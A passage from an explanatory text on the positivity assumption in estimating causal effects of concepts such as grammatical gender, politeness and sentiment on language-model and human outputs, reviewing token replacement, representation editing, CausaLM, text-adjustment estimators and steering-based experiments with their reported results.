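The restriction also makes the result harder to interpret. Changing "programador" to "programadora" changes the grammatical gender of the word and, in most sentences, the gender of the person. Nouns for things have only grammatical gender, so they would be the natural place to study it by itself, but positivity excludes them. An average effect estimated from nouns such as "programador" therefore combines the effects of both kinds of gender, and it does not extend to the words for bridges or tables.

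"Madre" (mother) and "padre" (father) are separate dictionary entries, so strictly each lemma has only one gender and positivity fails here too. Amini and colleagues use a hypothetical lemma of parenthood for this pair, which avoids the failure because that lemma can take either gender.

This works only if the two words differ only in gender once we account for parenthood. That is a reasonable assumption for many sentences, such as "My mother arrived late", but doubtful for others. The plural "los padres" can mean parents of both sexes, while "las madres" means only mothers, so replacing the first with the second may also remove fathers from the sentence. And if texts associate childcare more with mothers than with fathers, the model may respond to that association. Whether that response is part of the effect of gender depends on what the researcher means by gender.

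Without such a limit, a shared lemma could remove any violation. We could invent a lemma "crossing" with the masculine form "puente" and the feminine form "pasarela", and both genders would have a probability above zero. The difference between a road bridge and a footbridge would still affect the output, but we would count that effect as part of the effect of gender. Redefining the context this way replaces the positivity violation with another problem, that of edits that change more than the concept. The shared lemma for "madre" and "padre" is easier to defend because their dictionary meanings differ only in gender.

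### Concepts that can vary separately

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe a similar requirement in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They call two concepts causally separable if an output word is well defined for every combination of their values. Language (English or French) and gender are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable, because no word can become both French and Russian.

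Park and colleagues apply the definition to words that the model produces, but we can also apply it to the model's input. The gender of a noun is not separable from the lemma "puente", but gender is separable from the home context because anyone can write a sentence about a father at home.

Separability is weaker than positivity because it requires only that every combination exist, not that each have a probability above zero in the target population. In the modified example, all the home sentences have feminine nouns, so positivity fails even though the language allows masculine ones. Park and colleagues draw a related distinction. They assume that separable concepts are independent among words drawn at random from the vocabulary, but they do not assume this for natural text, where such concepts may be correlated. For instance, French texts might mention men more often than English texts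 do.

A structural violation can therefore occur either because the language lacks the combination, as with a feminine "puente", or because writers in the target population never use it. Token replacement can produce a valid sentence with that combination only in the second case.

Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that the variation available to a researcher limits what can be identified. We can't test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without seeing one change while the other stays the same. Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown respects. With enough variety in the pairs, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it won't recover either one separately.

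The argument is about finding concepts in a model's activations, but it also applies to estimating their effects. Suppose a corpus contains only positive reviews of comedies, for which the model outputs 0.30, and negative reviews of horror films, for which it outputs 0.10. The difference of 0.20 could come entirely from sentiment or entirely from topic. Positive sentiment could even lower the output, if comedy as a topic raises it by more.

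Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. In the workplace and home example, the hypotheses that the average effect is −0.05, 0.10 and 0.45 belong to the same class.

An equivalence class depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not show which is which, but a magnet will. A researcher who has only a corpus and the outputs for its sentences can narrow the average effect only to between −0.05 and 0.45, but one who can also run the model can write a home sentence with a masculine noun and observe the missing output.

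## Running the model on combinations that do not occur in ordinary text

The main objection to worrying about positivity is that a language model returns an output for any string of tokens, however unlikely. An epidemiologist cannot perform a hysterectomy on someone born without a uterus, but a researcher whose corpus has no home sentences with masculine nouns can write some and run the model on them. If the output is 0.30, the effect in home sentences is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, a single number instead of a range from −0.05 to 0.45.

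### What running the model settles

The objection is correct about the output. A researcher who computes f(c, z) directly has every term in the adjustment formula, so the corpus propensities do not affect the calculation.

Running the model on a string cannot show that the string is a valid counterfactual. The model returns an output for the new home sentences, which are valid only because the language allows them, but it also returns one for the ungrammatical "la puente".

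A valid string may still have little to do with how people use the model. Suppose two models agree on every sentence in ordinary text, but for masculine nouns at home the first gives an output of 0.30 and the second 0.90. The average effect is 0.10 for the first model and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40 for the second. Both figures are correct, but someone who uses the models only on ordinary text couldn't tell them apart. The difference matters much more to someone who expects the missing sentences to turn up later, for example because the model will get new users, than to someone who wants to explain the model's current outputs.

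### The man who gives birth

The pair "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The woman gave birth to 6 babies") and "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies") raises this question of relevance with a grammatical sentence. Amini and colleagues defend using the odd second sentence because it still has a meaning and breaks the usual link between gender and childbirth. Both sentences mention childbirth, so subtracting the model's output for one from its output for the other removes its response to childbirth.

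Only one of the two sentences contains the mismatch, so the subtraction does not remove the model's response to it. In the invented example below, f is the probability that the text continues with an expression of surprise.

| Context | Output, "el hombre" | Output, "la mujer" | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... llegó tarde" (arrived late) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "... dio a luz a 6 bebés" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

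The 0.30 is a real individual effect, since changing the gender changed the output. But it comes from combining a man with childbirth, and we should not expect a similar effect in other sentences. If 1 percent of the contexts are about childbirth and the rest resemble the first row, the average effect is 0.003, all of it from sentences that people rarely write.

The defence therefore separates gender from the meaning of the context, but not from the plausibility of the whole sentence. Either the masculine or the feminine version can be implausible. Changing "El hombre se afeitó la barba" ("The man shaved his beard") to "La mujer se afeitó la barba" makes the feminine version implausible, and the effect of this on the model enters the difference with the opposite sign from cases where the masculine version is implausible. The two effects cancel only if they are equally common and equally strong.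 That is doubtful in the larger Spanish treebank, where most gender edits turn a masculine noun into a feminine one.

### Extrapolation beyond the data

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have argued about unnatural inputs for years. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, criticise several popular methods that change one feature and leave the others alone. One of these, partial dependence, sets a feature to the same value c in every row of the data and averages the predictions:

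PD(c) = (1/n) Σ f(c, zᵢ)

The difference PD(c₁) − PD(c₀) is the paired estimator, so the criticism applies to token replacement too. Another method, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error grows. In a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column would produce pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

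Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data, where they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions ranked them in the same order. They then gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks now ranked these two above features 3 to 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

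The reason is extrapolation, or predicting on inputs far from any training data. When two features are strongly correlated, few rows combine a high value of one with a low value of the other, but shuffling creates many such rows. Each tree in a random forest predicts the average outcome of the training rows it groups with the new input. In an empty region, those rows may be far from the input and have very different outcomes. Hooker and Mentch show this in a second simulation, where the outcome depends only on feature 1. The forest's predictions followed feature 1 where there was training data, but elsewhere they also changed with feature 2.

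Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also make this argument in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They call unrestricted shuffling flawed because of extrapolation errors and propose three methods that reduce or eliminate them. Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, shuffling a feature only in ways that respect its relationship with the others. In the birth sentence, this would replace one feminine noun with another, which would avoid the odd sentence, but we could not estimate the effect of gender there.

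In these simulations, the correct ranking comes from the equation that generated the data, not from the function that the forest learned. Shuffling gives the correct ranking when applied to the equation. It also accurately describes the forest, whose predictions do change with feature 2 in the empty region. The methods mislead someone who uses the forest to learn about the world, but a researcher who studies a language model usually wants to learn about the model.

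### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend unnatural inputs by distinguishing the features of a real object from the inputs fed into an algorithm. The effect of the word "hombre" on an output is a question about a technical system, so it does not depend on whether men can give birth. The only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output. On this view, the expected output after setting some inputs is the average over the usual distribution of the remaining inputs, without conditioning on the ones that were set. For one concept c and its context Z, this is E[f(c, Z)], the same quantity that defines the average effect.

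They discuss Shapley values, a way of dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. An input's credit is the average change in the expected output when it becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and that both inputs are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half. The combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur. For the input (1, 1), the two ways of computing the expected output give different credit to x₂:

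- Conditioning: finding out that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 too. If we already know x₁, finding out x₂ adds nothing. The average of 0.5 and 0 is 0.25, which is half of the total credit.
- Setting: if we set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from its usual distribution, the expected output stays at 0.5. The credit is 0.

The function ignores x₂, so the correct answer is 0. To get this answer, we have to run the function on the input (0, 1), which has probability zero. Someone who ran the function only on natural inputs could not discover that it ignores x₂.

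In this example we know the function, but a learned function raises a further difficulty. Suppose an algorithm trains only on the two combinations that occur. All of the following functions fit its data perfectly:

| Learned function | Output for (0, 0) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1) | Average effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

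Running the trained model on (0, 1) shows which of the three functions it learned. Nothing in the data favoured that function over the other two, so something else must have determined which one the model learned.

### What the model learned and what it did not

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) suggest that a model's output on unfamiliar input may depend on its prior, meaning the assumptions built into its design, and on the random seed used in training. They study explanations of text classifiers that remove tokens, often by substituting a special mask token, and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Earlier critics had objected that the fall might reflect either the missing information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reply that this ambiguity does not arise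 for a single trained model, because replacing the tokens changed its prediction, and a model for which the same input was familiar would be a different model.

They object instead that such explanations are "socially misaligned", meaning they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then explains each prediction by masking the word. Every explanation compares the prediction with the output for the mask token alone. Because the mask token never appeared in the training data, that output depends largely on the prior and the settings used in training.

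Simulations by Hooker and Mentch support the same conclusion. The partial dependence curves of their neural networks varied more between simulations when the features were correlated than when they were independent.

The stranger the edited text is, the more this objection applies to token replacement. "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" consists of common words in a normal order, and the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet probably included men giving birth in jokes, fiction and news about transgender men. The model's output is therefore likely to reflect what it learned in training more than a small classifier's response to an unfamiliar symbol does. If a classifier is inexpensive to train, a researcher can test whether its response to edited text is arbitrary by training several copies with different random seeds. If the copies agree on the original sentences but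 disagree on the edited ones, the measured effect in those contexts is largely due to chance differences in training. Few researchers could afford to train several copies of a large language model.

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on the unusual inputs. For each training example, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. This made the classifiers much more robust to missing tokens and lowered their accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. By their own reasoning, however, the extra training produces a different model, so the method suits people who are about to train a classifier but not those who want to explain an existing one.

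### Recombining the parts of a representation

If no valid string expresses the missing combination, a researcher can edit the model's activations instead of the text. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, work with the representation h from which a model computes the next-token distribution. Their concept is a property of the next word, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. They assume that the information about this concept lies in a small part of the space of representations, so that each h is the sum of two components:

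h = h∥ + h⊥

Here h∥ carries the concept and h⊥ carries everything else. A projection matrix P gives h⊥ = Ph and leaves h∥ = (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix.

An obvious test for a good P is that h⊥ should contain no information about the concept. A small example shows why this test fails. Suppose a model produces only two verb forms, "goes" with probability 0.7 and "walk" with probability 0.3, and that h∥ encodes the number and h⊥ the lemma. Even after someone removes h∥, the lemma reveals the number, because "go" always occurs in the singular and "walk" in the plural. The information that h⊥ contains about number is

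−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

which is all the information there is. To reduce it to zero, we would have to delete the lemma as well. The cause is a failure of positivity, since the plural of "go" and the singular of "walk" both have a probability of zero.

Guerner and colleagues solve the problem by evaluating P under a different distribution, in which the two components are independent:

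q(h∥, h⊥) = p(h∥) p(h⊥)

This counterfactual distribution gives a positive probability to pairs that never occur together. If the model responds to every new pair with the matching verb form, the probabilities in the example become:

| Verb form | Ordinary text | Recombined components |
|---|---|---|
| goes | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| go | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| walks | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| walk | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

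Both lemmas are now singular 70 percent of the time, so the lemma no longer predicts the number. The correct P therefore passes the test. This step resembles the adjustment formula, which replaces p(z | c) with p(z), except that here the model generates the outputs for the missing combinations.

The same idea gives a formula for setting the concept of the next word:

p(x | h⊥, do(C = c)) = Σ p(x | h⊥ + (I − P)g) p(g | c)

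where x is the next word and the sum runs over representations g of other texts with the concept value c. Suppose the text so far is "The kids" and we want a singular verb. We keep the component h⊥ of "The kids", take the number component from a text that calls for a singular verb, such as "The dog", and add the two. The model then computes its next-word probabilities from the sum, and we average the results over many such texts. The derivation treats the concept as a separate random cause of h, whereas in an ordinary language model the preceding text determines h completely. Guerner and colleagues acknowledge this departure from reality but consider it minor.

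### Results for number and gender

To find P, the researchers used LEACE, an existing method for removing a concept from representations. They studied verb number in GPT-2 large and Llama 2, and adjective gender in a small French GPT-2. Two ratios, both ideally 1, show how well P separated the information about the concept from the rest. Erasure measures how much of that information is absent from h⊥, and encapsulation measures how much of it is present in h∥.

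| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The division was far from clean, but setting the grammatical number still worked well. Guerner and colleagues counted an intervention as a success if the model then preferred the verb form with the chosen number, for example "walks" after "The kids". For both English models, the success rate almost matched the accuracy with which the unedited models chose the correct form. For French gender, the intervention did worse than erasing the concept. They attribute this to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data. But they tested only one French model and one French concept, so we cannot tell whether the model, the concept or the language was responsible.

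They also used the formula to predict the effects in *CEBaB*, where the reference effects come from edited restaurant reviews. The following cosine distances are for classifiers that predict a rating from one to five stars. A distance of 0 means the predicted effect has the same direction as the reference effect, and 1 means the two directions are unrelated.

| Classifier | LEACE alone | LEACE with the do-formula | Best method from *CEBaB* |
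|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Recombining the components helped considerably for two classifiers and hardly at all for GPT-2. On a measure that also accounts for effect size, it did not beat the best *CEBaB* method for any of the three models. The benchmark is also an easy case for positivity, because restaurant reviews often combine good food with bad service. Accurate predictions there would not show that the method works for combinations that never occur.

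Amini and colleagues warn that editing representations makes it hard, if not impossible, to tell whether only the intended property has changed. A Spanish speaker can read "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies") and judge what is odd about it, but can't inspect a sum of two vectors this way. Measurements by Guerner and colleagues support the warning. The component for grammatical number also held about 22 percent of the model's other information about the next word in Llama 2, and about 13 percent in GPT-2 large. Like a text edit with side effects, replacing that component therefore changes more than grammatical number.

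### Removing a concept by further training

CausaLM avoids both the unusual string and the recombined vector. Feder and colleagues retrain the model so that it can no longer use the concept, then give it the original text. They start with BERT and continue its normal training, which consists of predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. They also add two classifiers that read BERT's representations. One predicts the concept under study, such as gender, and the other predicts a concept that the researchers want to preserve, such as race. The training minimises

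L(words) + L(sentences) + L(preserved concept) − λ L(studied concept)

where each L is the error on one task and λ sets the weight of the last term. Because of the minus sign, BERT changes its representations to make the studied concept harder to predict, even as the classifier for that concept keeps trying to predict it.

The researchers then train one sentiment or mood classifier on the original representations and another on the new ones. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' label probabilities, then average these sums over all texts. The procedure's main advantage for concepts such as topic is that it needs no edited texts, since changing a document's topic would mean rewriting the whole document.

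CausaLM estimates the effect of removing a concept such as gender from the representation, whereas the average effect in the rest of this subject comes from changing the concept's value, for example by replacing "man" with "woman". Suppose a classifier gives "angry" a probability of 0.70 for a man and 0.60 for a woman, and a version without access to gender gives 0.65 for both. Switching the gender changes the probability by 0.10, but removing it changes the probability by 0.05. CausaLM also takes the absolute value of the effect for each text, so effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

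Feder and colleagues compared their estimates with effects measured on edited texts. To measure the effect of adjectives, they deleted them all from product and film reviews, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". To measure the effects of gender and race, they switched names and pronouns in template sentences about people's moods. They also made versions of the datasets in which the concept was correlated with the label.

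| Concept | Correlation with label | Effect from edited texts | CausaLM | Comparison of separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | None added | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Adjectives | Strong | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |
| Gender | None added | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Gender | Strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| Race | None added | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| Race | Strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 |

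CausaLM was much closer to the reference values than the group comparison was in every row, and its largest error was 0.039. Small effects are less certain, since its estimate for race without an added correlation is more than three times the reference value. The test is fairer for adjectives than for gender and race. Deleting adjectives removes the concept, as CausaLM does, but switching "he" to "she" changes the concept's value, so the last four rows compare two different kinds of effect.

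The retraining removed most of the information it was meant to remove. Classifiers trained to recover gender from the new representations did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy on the preserved concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Feder and colleagues caution that the retraining may also have damaged concepts they did not test. If so, the estimate would include the effect of losing those concepts too.

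Retraining does not fully avoid the positivity assumption either. If the studied concept and the preserved one always change together, any representation that can be used to predict one can also be used to predict the other, just as the number of "goes" and "walk" could be predicted from the lemma. No training can then remove one concept from BERT's representations and keep the other. The experiments did not test this case, because the researchers added correlations between the studied concept and the label, not between the studied concept and the preserved one.

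## Estimating effects from existing texts that already reveal the concept

When the outcome is a human response, such as whether a company replied to a complaint, a researcher may have only the complaints people sent and the replies they received, and no way to observe the response to an edited complaint. The same problem arises with logged outputs from a model that is no longer available. The researcher then has to compare different texts and adjust for differences in their contexts. Most of the methods below were built for human responses, but the last one, matching, was built for model outputs.

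### Adjusting for the whole text

Polite and rude complaints may differ in subject, length and quality of writing, and nobody has a complete list of such confounders. Gui and Veitch explain why adjusting for the whole text fails, even though the text contains everything its reader saw. Politeness is a property of the text, so the whole text X determines whether a complaint is polite. The propensity P(C = 1 | X), where C is 1 for polite and 0 for rude, is therefore always exactly 0 or 1, and no rude complaint has the same text as a polite one.

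Gui and Veitch call this an apparent violation of positivity. People may well send both polite and rude complaints on every subject. Overlap disappears only because the adjustment includes the words that express politeness, so leaving those words out can restore it. No choice of adjustment could restore overlap when the violation is structural, as with the missing feminine form of "puente".

In practice, researchers adjust for an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. A crude embedding may record little more than the subject. Suppose 40 percent of complaints about fraud are polite. If we adjust only for the subject, each polite fraud complaint has a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5. Now suppose the embedding also records whether the word "please" occurs, and only 5 percent of fraud complaints without it are polite. Each polite complaint in that group has a weight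 of 1/0.05 = 20. If the embedding captures tone perfectly, the propensities are 0 and 1 again.

Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. Richer embeddings leave too little variation in the concept, while weaker ones omit confounders. Better language models make the first problem worse because their embeddings capture more of what a text expresses.

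Using many features can also destroy overlap when the text does not contain the treatment. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study treatments such as intravenous fluids, using doctors' and nurses' notes as a record of the confounders. In one simulation, a single hidden confounder influenced the treatment, and treated and untreated cases overlapped well on it. The researchers estimated the propensities from many sparse features related to that confounder, and as they added features, a larger share of the estimates fell below 0.03 or above 0.97. The true propensities were moderate, but the model had fit chance patterns that separated the two groups. More data would help here, but not when the text reveals the concept.

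### Splitting the text into three parts

Gui and Veitch's solution starts by assuming that a text has parts with different causes, which the researcher doesn't have to label. In the complaint "Please could you look into an error: my card was charged twice," the opening request comes from the writer's politeness alone, and "card" and "twice" come from the subject alone. The word "error" depends on both, since a ruder customer might have written "theft", but only in a complaint about money.

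Let W stand for the part that depends on the context alone together with the part that depends on both. Gui and Veitch estimate a controlled direct effect, which changes the concept but leaves W as it was:

CDE = E{ E[Y | W, do(C = 1)] − E[Y | W, do(C = 0)] | C = 1 }

where Y is the outcome. This differs from the average effect in two ways. The outer expectation covers only texts that have the concept value 1, here the polite complaints. It also excludes any influence that passes through words like "error". Suppose politeness raises the chance of a reply by 0.10, of which 0.07 comes from phrases like "please could you" and 0.03 from writing "error" instead of "theft". The controlled direct effect is 0.07, while a token replacement that changed all of these words would measure 0.10.

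W is unknown, so nobody can adjust for it directly. Gui and Veitch prove that two numbers are enough. Let Q(c, X) be the expected outcome for a text with the content of X and the concept value c. Adjusting for the pair

η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

gives the controlled direct effect under three conditions. The causal graph with the three-part text must be correct, readers must perceive the concept value that the writer intended, and W must leave the concept uncertain:

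0 < P(C = 1 | W) < 1

To see why the pair is enough, suppose that complaints about double charges and complaints about late statements both have a 50 percent chance of a reply if rude and a 60 percent chance if polite. Both subjects have the pair (0.50, 0.60), so we can group them together. Even if most of the polite complaints in the group are about double charges and most of the rude ones are about late statements, comparing polite with rude complaints still gives an effect of 0.10, because the two subjects have the same expected outcomes.

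The pair also preserves overlap. It depends only on W, so the propensity given the pair is an average of the propensities given W, and an average of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is also strictly between 0 and 1. For example, if texts with the same value of the pair are half complaints about double charges, of which 70 percent are polite, and half complaints about late statements, of which 40 percent are polite, the propensity in that group is 55 percent.

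This argument assumes that the opening phrases affect the outcome only by making the complaint polite, so "please" and "kindly" must have the same effect. This is again the assumption of treatment variation irrelevance. It may be roughly true for a busy clerk, but it is less plausible for a language model, whose output can change with any token.

### From two predictions to an estimate

The estimator has three steps:

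1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with one output layer for texts with C = 0 and another for texts with C = 1. Gui and Veitch use DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. They divide the data into five parts and make the predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four.
2. Estimate the propensity g from the two predicted outcomes alone, without looking at the text again.
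3. Combine the predictions and the propensities:

(1/n₁) { Σ [Yᵢ − Q(0, Xᵢ)] − Σ [Yᵢ − Q(0, Xᵢ)] gᵢ/(1 − gᵢ) }

The first sum runs over the n₁ polite complaints and compares their actual outcomes with what the model predicts if they had been rude. If 60 percent received a reply and the model predicted 45 percent, the difference is 0.15. The second sum measures the error in the model's predictions for the rude complaints, weighted to resemble the polite ones. If those predictions are 0.05 too low, the estimate falls to 0.10. A rude complaint with a propensity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 0.99 the weight would be 99, so poor overlap still makes the estimate unstable.

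This correction makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in the predictions. The estimate's error depends mainly on the product of the errors in steps 1 and 2, so two errors of about 0.1 contribute only about 0.01. The outcome model's error can therefore shrink much more slowly as the sample grows than it would need to if the researcher used the model's predictions alone.

Step 1 needs two separate output layers because the text already reveals the concept. A model with a single output could predict equally well from X without using C, and changing C would then appear to have no effect. Separate layers must still extrapolate, however. The layer for rude texts is trained only on rude texts, but step 3 uses its prediction for every polite text. That prediction is right only if it doesn't depend on phrases like "please could you", which rarely or never appear in the layer's training data,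 so that data can't be used to check this.

### Bias and coverage

Gui and Veitch tested the estimator on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The concept was whether a review gave five stars or one to two stars. They simulated the outcome from a formula so that they would know the true effect. The confounder was whether the product was a CD: 60 percent of CD reviews had five stars, compared with 80 percent of the others. The table gives the results for a true effect of 1, over 100 simulations per row. "Outcome only" is the average difference between the two predictions, without steps 2 and 3. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

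| Noise | Confounding | Bias, outcome only | Bias, all three steps | Coverage, outcome only | Coverage, all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0% | 57% |
| Low | High | 0.376 | 0.059 | 0% | 84% |
| High | Low | 0.563 | 0.088 | 0% | 87% |
| High | High | 0.548 | 0.049 | 0% | 80% |

Without any adjustment, the bias was about 1.07 with low confounding and 2.14 with high confounding. The full estimator removed most of this bias. When the true effect was zero, the full estimator again did better than the predictions alone in three of the four settings. In the fourth, with low noise and low confounding, its bias was 0.114, compared with 0.076 for the predictions alone.

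The confidence intervals are still too narrow and contain the true effect less often than the intended 95 percent of the time. Gui and Veitch trace this to inaccurate outcome predictions. Coverage rose to almost 95 percent in the simulations with the best predictions, but someone working with real data can't tell whether their predictions are that accurate.

The method for estimating the propensity mattered too. In the simulations, intervals from a simple nearest-neighbour method contained the true effect at most 39 percent of the time, although in theory the method is accurate enough when the propensity is estimated from only two numbers. Plain logistic regression did as well as the best method. The simulations were also favourable in that their single confounder had ample overlap.

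They also applied the estimator to complaints that consumers had sent to a US financial regulator, with a response within 15 days as the outcome. A plain comparison suggested that politeness lowered the chance of a timely response by 3.8 percentage points. After adjustment, the estimate was an increase of 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the adjustment, but the true effect is unknown, and the coverage in the simulations suggests that the interval is too narrow.

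### What must still overlap

The method removes only the positivity failure caused by words that only express the concept. If nobody writes politely about fraud, W determines the concept for those complaints, and their outcome under politeness remains unknown. Gui and Veitch point out that researchers can detect such a failure from the propensity given η, if they have estimated η well.

That proviso is hard to satisfy where detection matters most. In the earlier workplace and home example, suppose all home sentences have feminine nouns and their output is 0.50, the same as for feminine nouns at work. The data include no outputs for masculine nouns at home. If the model extrapolates from the workplace and predicts 0.60, both contexts have the pair (0.50, 0.60). The combined group contains nouns of both genders, so the estimated propensities look acceptable even though the home context has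 no overlap.

### A generator's own representation

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, get information about confounders from the language model that writes the texts. Their main example is an earlier experiment by Fong and Grimmer, in which 1,886 voters rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100. The concept is whether a biography mentions military experience. Imai and Nakamura have Llama 3 either write new biographies or repeat existing ones word for word, and they record its internal activations, R. When the model chooses the most probable token at every step, R completely determines the text, so it contains every confounder in the text.

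For the same reason, R also determines the concept, so adjusting for it directly would again produce propensities of 0 and 1. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a network to compress R into a shorter summary that predicts voters' ratings, with separate outputs for biographies with and without military experience. They estimate the propensity only after this training, using the summary alone. They then combine the predicted ratings and the propensity in a formula much like Gui and Veitch's, but for the average effect over all biographies.

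The two approaches disagree mainly about the order of these steps. Gui and Veitch give DistilBERT a third output layer that predicts the concept during training, to keep the network from discarding words like "error", which depend on both the concept and the context. Imai and Nakamura object that a summary trained to predict the concept will preserve whatever reveals it, so the propensity given the summary is again 0 or 1. This objection applies fully to adjusting for that summary, but Gui and Veitch adjust for the two predicted outcomes instead. These need not reveal the concept, although both are predicted from a representation that does.

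In Imai and Nakamura's own simulations, their estimator had less bias than existing methods, including Gui and Veitch's, and its confidence intervals had the correct coverage. This held for both repeated and new texts. In the real experiment, they found that military experience had a significant average effect on voters' ratings.

Estimating effects from existing texts still requires overlap, or positivity, which follows from an assumption called separability. Under separability, the concept is not a function of the confounding features, and those features do not change as a function of the concept. For example, one must be able to imagine the same biography with and without military experience, everything else being equal. Training the network does not guarantee overlap, and *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) cites an argument that adjusting for a representation can still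 cause bias from poor overlap when the representation encodes the treatment.

The approach suggests a way to study a model's outputs from existing texts. The model's activations contain everything in the text that its output depends on, so they would include every confounder. The researcher would still have to compress the activations until they no longer revealed the concept.

### Subtracting the concept from an embedding

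Feldman and colleagues remove the concept from the embedding itself. They designed their method for experiments in which people respond to texts from a steered language model, meaning one whose activations are altered as it writes. They choose what to alter using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as insults or Marxism.

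One method adds some amount of one feature's direction to the activations at every token. It then measures how strongly the feature is present in each finished text and compares the top fifth of texts with the bottom fifth. Each original prompt must have produced at least one text in each group, which guarantees that the groups overlap on every prompt.

Steering changes more than the chosen feature. In one example, a model playing a city council member responds to a speaker who wants to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the response supports the ban. With some steering towards insults, it expresses concern about the ban's effect on businesses, and with more steering, it attacks the speaker. Because the stance changes along with the tone, the texts are not clean counterfactual pairs, and a comparison has to adjust for the rest of their content.

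A full embedding predicts the steered feature almost perfectly, which again removes overlap. Feldman and colleagues therefore residualise the embedding by predicting each of its numbers from the concept value and keeping only the difference between the actual number and the prediction. If one number averages 0.8 in insulting texts and 0.2 in the others, an insulting text with 0.9 and a non-insulting one with 0.3 both become 0.1. A simpler variant drops the embedding's first principal component, the direction in which the texts differ most, because effective steering concentrates much of the information about the feature there.

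They also prove a limit on the error that imperfect controls can cause. The estimated and true effects, for texts with the same controls, differ by at most

2Lδ

Here δ measures how much the rest of the content still differs between the two concept values among texts with the same controls, and L is the most that the expected outcome can change per unit of that difference. If δ is 0.2 and L is 0.5, the stated bound limits the error to at most 0.2. The proof gives a tighter limit, Lδ. The bound also requires propensities bounded away from 0 and 1. It shows what a good set of controls has to achieve, but it can't be calculated for a real study because nobody can measure the rest of the content separately from the concept.

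The researchers generated 607,500 texts with three language models and simulated the outcomes with 200 formulas. The true average effect was always 5. The table shows the average size of the bias, excluding features that responded poorly to steering.

| Model that wrote the texts | Full embedding | Residualised embedding | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
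| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Adjusting for the full embedding gave estimates that were off by about 80 percent of the true effect, and both remedies reduced the error to between 20 and 32 percent. But for features that responded poorly to steering, residualising sometimes failed completely. With Qwen, the average bias for these features was 379 after residualising, compared with 0.8 after dropping the first component.

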